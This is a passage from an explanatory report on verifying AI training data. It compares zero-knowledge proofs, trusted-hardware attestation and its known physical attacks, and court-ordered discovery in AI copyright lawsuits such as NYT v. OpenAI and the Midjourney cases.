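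*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which removes that burden. Each step's proof also shows that the previous step's proof was valid, so the verifier checks only the last one. However, the proofs take much longer to generate. The first version took 22 minutes per step with batches of 16 images, and the published version took about 15 minutes.

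Later systems cover large language models by proving only *LoRA* fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested *zkLoRA* on models with up to 13 billion weights, one training example at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster proofs and combines 10,000 of them into one in about nine minutes. Producing those 10,000 proofs one after another would take about 47 hours at the fastest setting it reports for a standard configuration. The paper doesn't name the model or give its size, and its reference list gives the wrong author names for Kaizen, so its figures deserve less trust than the others.

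The table gives the main measurements. ZkAudit is the system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues:

| System | Model and number of weights | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 | 70 minutes for the run | Under 350 MB | 27 s |
| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million | 0.86 s per step | 8.7 kB per step, with commitments | 0.19 s per step |
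| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million | 882 s per step | 1.63 MB for the run | 0.13 s for the run |
| ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Image classifier, 3.5 million | 47.5–328 s per image | 9 kB | 0.01 s |
| zkLoRA, Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3–13 billion (few of them trained) | 278–803 s per example, with commitments | 136–233 MB for the commitments | 2–4 s |
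| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Unnamed language model | 17–31 s per step | 4.1 MB for the run | 0.18 s for the run |

None of these systems has proved the pretraining of a language model. As a rough extrapolation, if Kaizen's proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, each training step of a model with a billion weights would take about 24 hours to prove. The 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' small experiment would then take about 50 years. Each of those steps also processed half a million tokens, compared with 16 small images in Kaizen's, which would add to the proving time.

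This estimate could be wrong by a large factor. The same calculation from zkDL's figure gives about a minute and a half per step, because zkDL uses a simpler network and doesn't combine its proofs into one. A developer could also divide the work among many machines. But proving a run of trillions of tokens is impractical on either figure, and replay takes far less computation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties will trust only cryptography, and sampling or trusted hardware for frequent checks.

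### Answering an auditor's questions

A proof of training doesn't tell the novelist whether her book was in the data. ZkAudit adds a second stage for such questions:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each item in its dataset.
2. It trains on the items in an order fixed by a public source of random numbers, so it can't choose an order that steers the model.
3. It publishes a commitment to the final weights and a proof that it trained them on the committed data.
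4. An auditor sends a function *F*, which is a program that takes the data and weights as input.
5. The developer runs *F* privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the same data and weights as before.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest a copyright check as one such function. The novelist could ask whether any document shares a 40-word passage with her book and receive only a yes or a no. This check would find a slightly different edition, which an exact search in a Merkle tree would miss. But the developer would have to prove that it had searched every document, so checking trillions of tokens would itself take a lot of computation. The function also needs a list of protected works or some other definition of them, because a program cannot determine from a text alone whether the developer had permission to use it.

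The researchers tested copyright audits and other kinds, such as checking whether a recommender system was censoring posts. They put the cost of an audit as low as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The developer and auditor could instead compute jointly on hidden data, but the researchers estimated that training an eight-layer image network this way could require 5 petabytes of communication.

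ZkAudit doesn't require the auditor to trust the developer or a third party with the data. One version depends on a setup with a secret number that nobody may know, as in the Delft protocol. More than 75 parties contributed to that setup, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Another version needs no setup.

The system reveals the model's architecture, and publishing one commitment per item reveals how many items the dataset contains. xAI has claimed that the size of its datasets is a trade secret. The answers can also leak information, since an auditor who can choose any *F* could ask for the first document. The two sides therefore have to agree on which questions are allowed.

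### Proving the loss on a chosen text

Proving a property of the finished weights avoids the computation needed to prove every training step. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues propose showing that the weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data. This makes sense for a simple model with a single best set of weights, but a large neural network has no known optimum to compare with.

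*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training data out of the proof. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses a text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. This order prevents the developer from adapting the weights to the text. For a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The smaller models' proofs are 17 to 20 megabytes, and the auditor can check any of the proofs in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once.

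These times cover only the operations that Liang and colleagues benchmarked. They measured the operations separately on artificial numbers, estimated some times from measurements at other sizes, and added up the results instead of timing one complete proof. They also call their system, zkLLMPoT, more efficient than Kaizen, but it proves much less. It proves only what the finished model does with one text, whereas Kaizen proves how the weights were produced.

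A proven loss could still help the novelist, because her expert could run a membership test on a commercial model without seeing its weights, and the developer couldn't lie about the loss. But the test would keep its usual error rate. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of unused books as training data, it will flag just as many when the loss is proven.

Two other kinds of evidence would benefit more. One is the passage's extraction probability, which the system can determine by leaving the prompt out of the loss and measuring only the continuation. With a proven loss of 0.05 per token, the model would recite a 50-token passage in about 8 percent of attempts. Refusals and filters on the chatbot's answers wouldn't affect this result.

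An owner who had planted a canary could ask the developer to prove the model's loss on her string and on 999 alternatives. If hers had the lowest loss, the chance of a false positive would be at most one in a thousand. At 50 seconds each, the 1,000 proofs would take about 14 hours for a model with a billion weights, and perhaps less because the strings are short. She would also have to reveal the canary to the developer, so she could not use it again.

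For any of these tests, the novelist also needs to know that the committed weights belong to the chatbot the public uses. The developer could prove that a particular answer came from those weights, but such proofs are also slow. Liao and colleagues cite a proof time of just under 25 seconds for GPT-2, which has 117 million weights.

### What a valid proof leaves open

No proof described here can show that the developer obtained its data lawfully, because the equations are the same for a purchased e-book and a pirated copy.

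A proof can't show that the developer labelled its data truthfully either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* can enforce limits on kinds of material, such as a rule that no more than 5 percent of the examples in each pass carry a "medical" tag. But if the developer tags a dangerous laboratory protocol as "general", the proof will still be valid and the count will be wrong. Similarly, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that cryptography can show that a program retrieved a web page from a particular site, but not that the page is accurate.

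Like a replay log, a proof doesn't cover any secret training that produced the starting weights, so ZkAudit requires random starting weights or a public model. However, a public model may retain text from its earlier training. A company could prove that it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B only on its own product manuals, but the resulting model might still recite passages of *Harry Potter* that Llama had already memorized.

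Random starting weights don't fully solve this problem either. A developer could secretly train one model on pirated books, have it write a lot of text, and use that text to train a second model from scratch. The developer could then truthfully prove that the second model's training data contained none of the books.

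## Attestation by trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted equipment, but nobody can yet produce one for a large training run. A verifier who trusts a chip can get similar assurance with far less computation. Many server processors can create a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys the owner never has. The processor can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software ran in the TEE and on which inputs. If a developer trains a model inside a TEE, the attestation can link the finished weights to the data.

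Early TEEs protected a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary training software can run inside. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU.

### Remote attestation step by step

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe an attestation system for large generative models, which they built on an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU. For a training run, it works as follows:

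1. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its software. This hash is called the *measurement*.
2. Whoever wants the attestation sends a *challenge*, such as a new random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old attestation.
3. The training program hashes the dataset, the training settings, the model's architecture and the software that cuts text into tokens. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
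4. The processor puts the measurement, the challenge and these hashes into a report, and protects the report with a secret key inside the chip. A small Intel program checks the report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature, which she can trace back to Intel through a chain of certificates. She then checks the challenge and compares the measurements with reference values from Intel and Nvidia. The GPU's own signed statement is part of the evidence.

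She gets a claim of the form "this program read the dataset with this hash and wrote the weights with that hash", without seeing the data or the weights. If the dataset is the one the developer committed to earlier, a proof that the novel is absent from the commitment also applies to the model. The attestation also supports a completeness claim about the run, as long as the program can't read data it doesn't hash.

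### Hashing data on an untrusted disk

A large dataset doesn't fit in the TEE's memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk that the developer controls. The developer could let the program hash a harmless file, then replace it before training starts. To prevent this, the program hashes each document as training reads it. But training usually reads documents in random order, and the standard ways of combining hashes give a different result for each order.

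Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a *multiset hash*, which multiplies the hashes together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime *q*:

MSH = h(d₁, 1) · h(d₂, 2) · … · h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here h(dᵢ, i) is the hash of document *i* together with its position in the dataset. Suppose three documents have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and *q* is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by *q*, whatever order the program reads the documents in. If the developer replaces the second document with one whose hash is 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. Including the position in the hash exposes a developer that returns a document other than the one the program requested.

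The same property could help when many machines share the work. If one machine reads the first two documents and another reads the rest, their remainders are 4 and 7. The product, 28, again leaves a remainder of 6. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attestation of such distributed training to future work.

A multiset hash doesn't match an ordinary hash of the same data, so the system can produce a separate attestation that both hashes came from the same dataset. It can also attest to other operations, such as cleaning the data, fine-tuning a model or answering a question, and a verifier can join these attestations into a chain. With a complete chain, the novelist could confirm that the chatbot's answer came from weights trained on a particular dataset. Developers rarely provide anything like this today. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) notes that claims about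 training and release are rarely bound cryptographically to the models and data they describe.

### Slowdown

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on a collection of unpublished novels. Hashing each document as the program read it increased the training time from 401 to 425 minutes, or about 6 percent. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the increase was negligible. For fine-tuning three models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, the increase was 1 to 2 percent.

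Attestation slowed quicker operations much more, because hashing a document takes about 2.5 milliseconds regardless of the operation. Calculating statistics about the dataset took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74 percent. (The paper reports 42.5 percent, which is attestation's share of the total time.) A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the program hashes the weights. Over a session of 50 questions, the increase was 13 percent.

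These figures leave out the slowdown from the TEE itself, since the machines used for comparison also had TDX switched on. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that part on a server with eight B200 GPUs, by running the same work with the protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. Their benchmark covers both training and inference (running a finished model). The training results were:

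| Model | Number format | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights | bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights | FP8 (lower precision) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | Not stated | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. The increase came entirely from encrypting the data exchanged between GPUs, and the calculations inside each GPU were as fast as before. Inference slowed by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software, but by 30 to 40 percent with standard software.

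A slowdown of 13 percent is tiny compared with that of zero-knowledge proofs. The models are also far larger than any in the replay experiments. But the benchmark used a single server, and developers pretrain commercial models on many servers. In confidential mode, a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network, so traffic between servers takes a slower route through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the delay this causes or the time attestation takes.

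Older equipment is a further obstacle because Nvidia's A100, V100 and RTX 4090 have no TEE support, according to Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*. They propose leaving most of the work to unprotected GPUs while a TEE on the main processor repeats randomly chosen calculations. This added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to the training time, whereas training entirely in the TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long.

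They wanted to check that a developer adds the random noise required by *differential privacy*, a technique that limits the influence of any one record on the model. They can tolerate a few false steps for this purpose, because up to about 50 gave a cheating developer little benefit in their experiments. Fewer false steps can be tolerated in a copyright dispute, because a single step can include a whole novel.

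### When both sides have something to hide

A TEE can also run a test on a finished model when the developer won't show its weights and the auditor won't show her test data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a protocol for this in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The TEE creates an encryption key and attests that the key came from inside it. The developer then encrypts its weights for the TEE, and the auditor does the same with her test data and code. The TEE decrypts everything, runs the test and publishes only the overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the model, the code and the data.

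The prototype ran safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Most of the gap came from the lack of a GPU, since running the model on a CPU without the enclave still cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues thought a GPU version might reduce the overhead to a factor of five, and the later Blackwell measurements suggest it could be much smaller.

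The researchers had to compress the weights to fit them into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on one exam, compared with 58.9 percent for the original. Compression could also distort a membership score, which depends on small differences in loss.

Schnabl and colleagues tested only benchmarks, but the same arrangement would suit an owner who had planted a canary. With a zero-knowledge proof of the loss, she would have to reveal her string to the developer, while a TEE could compare it with the alternatives and release only its rank. The canary would stay secret, so she could use it again. The developer would have to let someone else's code run on its weights, but limiting the output to one number reduces what that code could leak.

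### The chip maker and the code

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the manufacturer, which designs the chip and holds the keys at the top of the certificate chain. Chip designs do have security flaws. Tom's Hardware reports on "Fabricked", an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that let a dishonest cloud company read protected memory and forge attestations without physical access to the machine. In February 2026 Intel disclosed flaws in TDX that it had found with Google, one of which could lead to full compromise, according to SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026). Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update. Because the measurements also cover the chip's firmware, a verifier can refuse attestations from machines that haven't installed the update, but this doesn't help with a training run that finished before anyone discovered the flaw.

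Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on trusted execution environments (TEEs) from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes forgery less likely to succeed but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one TEE exposes the weights and the test data. Repeating a whole training run this way would also multiply its cost.

The verifier must also trust the training program. An attestation identifies the program by its hash, but a program that secretly reads a second folder of pirated books also has a valid hash. Someone therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that its hash matches the attested one. If the developer considers the code a trade secret, an auditor bound to confidentiality could examine it and publish only the approved hash, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

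### Physical attacks

Three attacks published in late 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat its TEE with cheap equipment. In the most far-reaching, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained signing keys from fully updated Intel machines using equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. With the keys they could forge attestations, and they ran GPU work outside any TEE while passing Nvidia's checks. A developer could likewise train on pirated novels and produce a valid signature on a statement that it had used only Wikipedia.

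The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) wrote that the first two attacks were outside the scope of its protection and that it would not list them as a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the third. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

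Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to protect against. Whether the manufacturers' position is reasonable depends on who owns the machine. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company mostly needs protection from hackers and other customers, and can rely on the company to guard the building. In a dispute about training data, the developer is the suspect, and it often owns the servers and can open them whenever it likes. The $1,000 cost of the equipment would hardly deter a developer facing a claim as large as the one in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

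In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues again forged attestations on Intel TDX, using an attack described in *DDRop* (2026). The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

The available remedies depend more on where the chip is kept than on the chip itself. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of TEEs now accept attestations only from particular processors they know are in secure places. Intel recommends that anyone relying on an attestation find out how well the machine is physically protected, and says that owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. For training data, this means that the developer should train in a data centre guarded by someone else, such as a cloud company with no stake in the dispute,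 though the verifier then has to trust that company too.

The verifier must also be sure which machine she is connected to. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine TEE to a compromised machine without the user noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of the seven safeguards the researchers tested prevented this. The weakness matters most when someone sends secrets to a TEE, as the owner of a canary would, and less for a finished training attestation, which the verifier can check as a document.

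### Why attestation has to begin before training

The hashes in a training attestation are evidence only because the program calculated them while reading the data. A finished model's weights contain no such record, so a developer who puts an existing model into a TEE can attest to its exam score or its loss on the text of a novel, but not to which documents it was trained on.

To produce the missing evidence afterwards, the developer would have to repeat the entire training run inside a TEE and get the same weights. This would cost at least as much as the original run, and rounding differences could change the weights even if the developer was honest. The novelist's dispute is about a chatbot that already exists, so attestation is unlikely to help her. It could help with the company's next model if the company switches the system on before pretraining, which a developer with something to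 hide would not do voluntarily. Attesting only the fine-tuning would leave the pretraining data unchecked.

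## Court-ordered inspection under protective orders

The best record of an existing chatbot's training data is usually in the developer's files, which a court can order the developer to open. In American civil lawsuits, this happens during *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. Under a protective order, the novelist's expert could then search the dataset directly for her book, while the data stay hidden from the public and rival companies.

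### What a plaintiff can demand

Federal Rule 26(b)(1) lets each party obtain evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". A plaintiff can send the developer written questions, ask to inspect its files, ask it to admit or deny that it used her book, and question its witnesses under oath in a *deposition*.

Which data counts as relevant depends on the plaintiff's complaint. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists accused the image-generator company Midjourney and others of training on images from LAION, an organisation that publishes lists of links to billions of pictures. The artists asked for all of Midjourney's training datasets. Judge Lisa Cisneros of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), because their copyright claims covered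 only images from LAION's lists. The artists also expected Midjourney to argue that their works were a tiny fraction of its data. The judge answered that fair use depends on how much of a work someone copies, not on the work's share of a dataset. She thought a written question about the size and sources of the other data would probably be enough.

By January 2026, Midjourney had handed over most of the relevant data on hard drives, according to the parties' *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement* (2026). The artists' experts could therefore look for a painting in the LAION data. If they didn't find it, Midjourney might still have copied it from somewhere else. A novelist could avoid this problem by alleging that the developer copied her book, without limiting the claim to one collection.

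A dataset also doesn't show how the developer filtered it. The artists had to go back to the judge over this too, complaining in *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025) that Midjourney had described its filters only in general terms.

Plaintiffs may also have to disclose their own training data. In a separate case, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over images of their characters. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the studios to produce documents, including datasets, about any consumer image or video generators they were training on the same characters. Generators not intended for consumers were exempt. Such orders could deter a large publisher with its own AI projects from suing, but probably not a novelist.

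### Who may see the data

A developer cannot refuse discovery just because its data are a trade secret. Under Rule 26(c)(1)(G), it can ask the judge to order that the secret "be revealed only in a specified way", if it shows good cause. The two sides usually negotiate a protective order with several tiers. The other party's employees can often read "confidential" documents if they need them for the case. Only outside lawyers, approved experts and the court can read those marked "attorneys' eyes only", so a novelist suing the developer might win without seeing the evidence herself.

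Software companies wanted even tighter rules for source code, the human-readable text of their programs. The model protective order of California's Northern District, which includes Silicon Valley, gives code its own tier of protection. The owner puts the code on a secured, offline computer in a locked room. The other side's experts read it there and can ask for printouts of limited portions.

Lawyers have borrowed this arrangement from software cases, but it works less well for training data. An expert can learn a lot by reading a few thousand lines of code, but finding one novel among trillions of tokens requires fast computers and the expert's own search software. The expert witness Zeidman (2026) complains in *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* that even in software cases, parties with weak arguments exploit technologically outdated orders.

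English courts use *confidentiality clubs*, which let only named people see sensitive documents. English judges are more reluctant than American ones to exclude the client. In *TQ Delta v Zyxel* (2018), a patent case, the High Court said it would be exceptionally rare for a party's own staff to have no access to documents that matter at trial.

Most EU countries have no equivalent of American discovery. Under a 2004 directive on intellectual property, a claimant who has presented reasonable evidence can ask the court for specific evidence that the other side holds, subject to protection for confidential information. A 2016 directive on trade secrets lets courts restrict documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each party and the lawyers. This rule covers only trade secret lawsuits, although Germany extended similar protection to other civil cases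 in 2025. A novelist suing in Munich could ask for records about her own book, but she would probably find it much harder to get a whole dataset and check that it is complete.

### The New York Times inspection

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, and other publishers later brought similar suits. In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for documents about its use of Times articles and for a complete list of every item in its training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the Times inspect any pretraining data for ChatGPT's models that OpenAI could find "after a reasonable search".

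The fullest public account of what followed is a motion by the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026). The motion, filed on July 9, 2026, asks the court to punish OpenAI. It is one side's argument, though it quotes transcripts and earlier orders.

According to the motion, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in September 2024 that it did "not currently have tools" to search the datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops OpenAI provided. Judge Wang agreed. In November the publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down running searches.

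On November 20, 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all of their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI disputes this in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times requested a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times should not have been using to store its searches. It also says that no data were lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again. Both sides thus agree that the publishers had to repeat work because of a change to a machine that OpenAI controlled.

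Repeating such a search can take a long time. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens is about 40 terabytes of text. A computer that reads a gigabyte per second would need 11 hours to read it once, and one that reads a tenth as fast would need almost five days. An index would make later searches much faster, as long as it was preserved. The publishers say they spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them.

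#### The alleged search tools

The publishers now allege that OpenAI had tools all along to find their articles in its training data. According to their motion, the tools were built by the staff of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure and block the recitation of copyrighted text, who then sorted the articles by how likely a model was to recite them. The publishers also allege that at least one of OpenAI's outside lawyers knew that the company's statements to the court were false.

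The publishers base their claim mainly on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had signed five declarations for the company and gave a second deposition in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that most of this testimony is blacked out in the public documents. So outsiders can't tell whether Monaco said what the publishers claim.

OpenAI opposed the motion in mid-August. *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026) quotes its argument that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey’s, 2026) reports that the company calls the disputed conduct routine for a heavily litigated case. OpenAI had told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers were asking for. That could be true, since a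 tool for finding articles that a model might reproduce need not find every copy of every article. But even a partial list of Times articles in the data would have helped the publishers in 2024, when they had nothing to work from.

Judge Wang ordered Monaco's second deposition after concluding that the first had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of OpenAI. Her finding concerns how the company and its witness behaved at that deposition, and does not establish that OpenAI lied about its search tools. In March 2026 she put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She seems not to have ruled on the July motion either, since OpenAI's timeline of the case, which runs to October 30, lists several rulings in the company's favour but none on sanctions. Hendrix (2026), in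 *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial. His decision was still pending in November.

The sanctions could matter for verification because Rule 37 lets a judge treat a disputed fact as proven when a party disobeys a discovery order. A developer that obstructs an inspection could lose a dispute over whether its training data included a document, even if nobody finds the document there. The publishers have asked for such a finding about ChatGPT's answers, but not about the training data. They want only their costs for the time they spent in the sandbox.

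### The Midjourney order

The studios suing Midjourney obtained much better access. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarizes an order of September 29, 2026, which both sides had negotiated and Judge Joel Richlin approved. Midjourney must do the following:

1. Identify every place where it stores the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, and confirm in writing that these places hold all of the data.
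2. Copy everything to cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and that Midjourney cannot reach.
3. Supply a *manifest*, a list of what it has handed over.
4. Have a named person declare, under penalty of perjury, that it left nothing out. The studios may question that person in a deposition.

The copy includes captions and any *embedding vectors* that Midjourney has kept. An embedding vector is a list of numbers that describes an image's content, and similar images have similar vectors. The studios' experts could use the vectors to look for cropped or recoloured pictures of Darth Vader, which a search for identical files would miss.

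| | OpenAI inspection | Midjourney order |
|---|---|---|
| Where the experts search | A room and machines that OpenAI provides | Cloud storage that the studios' side controls |
| What the developer must provide | Pretraining data that it finds after a reasonable search | All image and video training data for the listed models |
| Assurance that nothing is missing | The company's statements, which the publishers dispute | A manifest, a declaration and a deposition |
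| Main danger | Slow or interrupted searches | Theft or misuse of a complete copy |

Midjourney had its own reason to accept the arrangement. Rule 33(d) lets a company answer a written question by handing over its records if finding the answer would be about as much work for either side. Midjourney chose this option in November 2025, so the studios now must search the records themselves. The order also says that Midjourney will have met its duty to produce the datasets once it complies. The two sides share the costs of transfer and storage.

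### Perjury and depositions as a completeness check

The studios can search everything they receive, but they have to rely on the declaration to know whether Midjourney left anything out. Under federal law, someone who knowingly makes a false statement about an important fact under penalty of perjury can go to prison for up to five years. An employee who would write something slightly misleading in a company statement might still refuse to take that risk personally.

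In a deposition, the studios' lawyers can ask the signer who compiled the list of storage locations, whether anyone compared it with the training code, and what the company has deleted. They can then check the answers against other evidence. Training scripts name the folders they read, cloud bills show how much data the company was storing, and engineers discuss new sources in emails. If the manifest listed 40 folders and a script for version 6 read from a 41st, the witness would have to explain the difference under oath. To hide the folder, Midjourney would have to alter the scripts and other records consistently, and everyone who knew about it would have to keep quiet.

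Perjury law punishes only deliberate lies, so a company could choose a signer who sincerely believes the list is complete because nobody told her about a missing folder. Rule 30(b)(6) partly addresses this problem. When a party deposes the company itself, the company must prepare its witness with the information reasonably available to the company, not just what the witness remembers.

Monaco testified for OpenAI under this rule. In a May 2025 declaration, he had said that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of ChatGPT conversations for specific content. The publishers say he contradicted this at his second deposition. If they are right, his declaration contained a false statement that came to light only at that deposition, more than two years after the Times sued and six weeks after the deadline for gathering facts.

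The studios obtained a stronger check on another set of Midjourney's records, its users' prompts and the resulting images. Two orders from August 2026 set out the method, and *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, by the litigation consultant Kelly Twigger, explains it in detail. Midjourney searches its database for each character's keywords, calculates a SHA-256 hash of every matching record's identifier, and hands over the 385 records with the lowest hashes. Midjourney can't steer the choice, because it can't predict or influence the hashes. It must also supply a list of all the matching identifiers and their hashes, so the studios can repeat the draw. If the list omits a record they know about, they can prove that the search missed it.

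The number 385 comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence:

n = 1.96² · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2

A sample of 385 can show roughly what share of the images depict Han Solo, but it is nearly useless for finding something rare. If one record in a thousand had a given feature, the sample would have a 68 percent chance of containing no such records. Finding one novel in a training set therefore requires searching all the data.

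Even a complete copy of the training data doesn't prove that the developer trained its model on that data and nothing else. The studios have to infer that from the scripts, logs and testimony. Replaying parts of the training would be a more direct test, if Midjourney has kept its checkpoints and the court orders it to provide them.

### What documents proved in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In the two best-known lawsuits by book authors, the developers' documents and admissions established which books they had copied. In his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup recounted that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. He held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. After that ruling, authors did not need to show that Claude had learned anything from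 a particular book, only that their books were in the downloaded collections, which they could do from lists of titles. Anthropic then agreed to what ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) calls the biggest copyright settlement so far.

*Kadrey v. Meta* shows how much more documents can reveal than tests on a model. Discovery established that Meta had downloaded books, including the plaintiffs', from pirate libraries and used them to train Llama. Judge Vince Chhabria noted in his ruling, also from June 2025, that even prompts designed to extract memorized text could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Without the documents, the plaintiffs would have had very little evidence that Meta had used their books, as Cooper and colleagues' results for *Sandman Slim* also suggest.

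Chhabria still ruled for Meta on training. Proof that Meta had used the plaintiffs' books was not enough, and they had offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for those books. In July 2026 he refused to let the plaintiffs appeal early on whether a fair use can excuse downloading from pirate sites (Copyhype, 2026).

### Where inspection falls short

Inspection is very expensive. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences before their request for sanctions, plus repeated cross-country trips to the sandbox. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery. An individual novelist couldn't pay for this, so she would probably have to join a class action or find lawyers willing to work for a share of the damages.

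A court also can't inspect data that no longer exist. OpenAI deleted pirated data, and the authors suing it want its messages with its lawyers about the deletion. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026), Judge Stein says that lawyer-client privilege may protect the messages, but that it is "not a good look" for the company to have changed its position. A company must preserve evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but it may be free to delete data before then. If there is proof that it later destroyed electronic evidence to deprive the other side of it, Rule 37(e) lets the judge tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. The jury would still have to guess which books were in the missing files.

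Preserving everything can conflict with privacy. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*). OpenAI objected that users and privacy laws require deletion. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting the conversations after the order.

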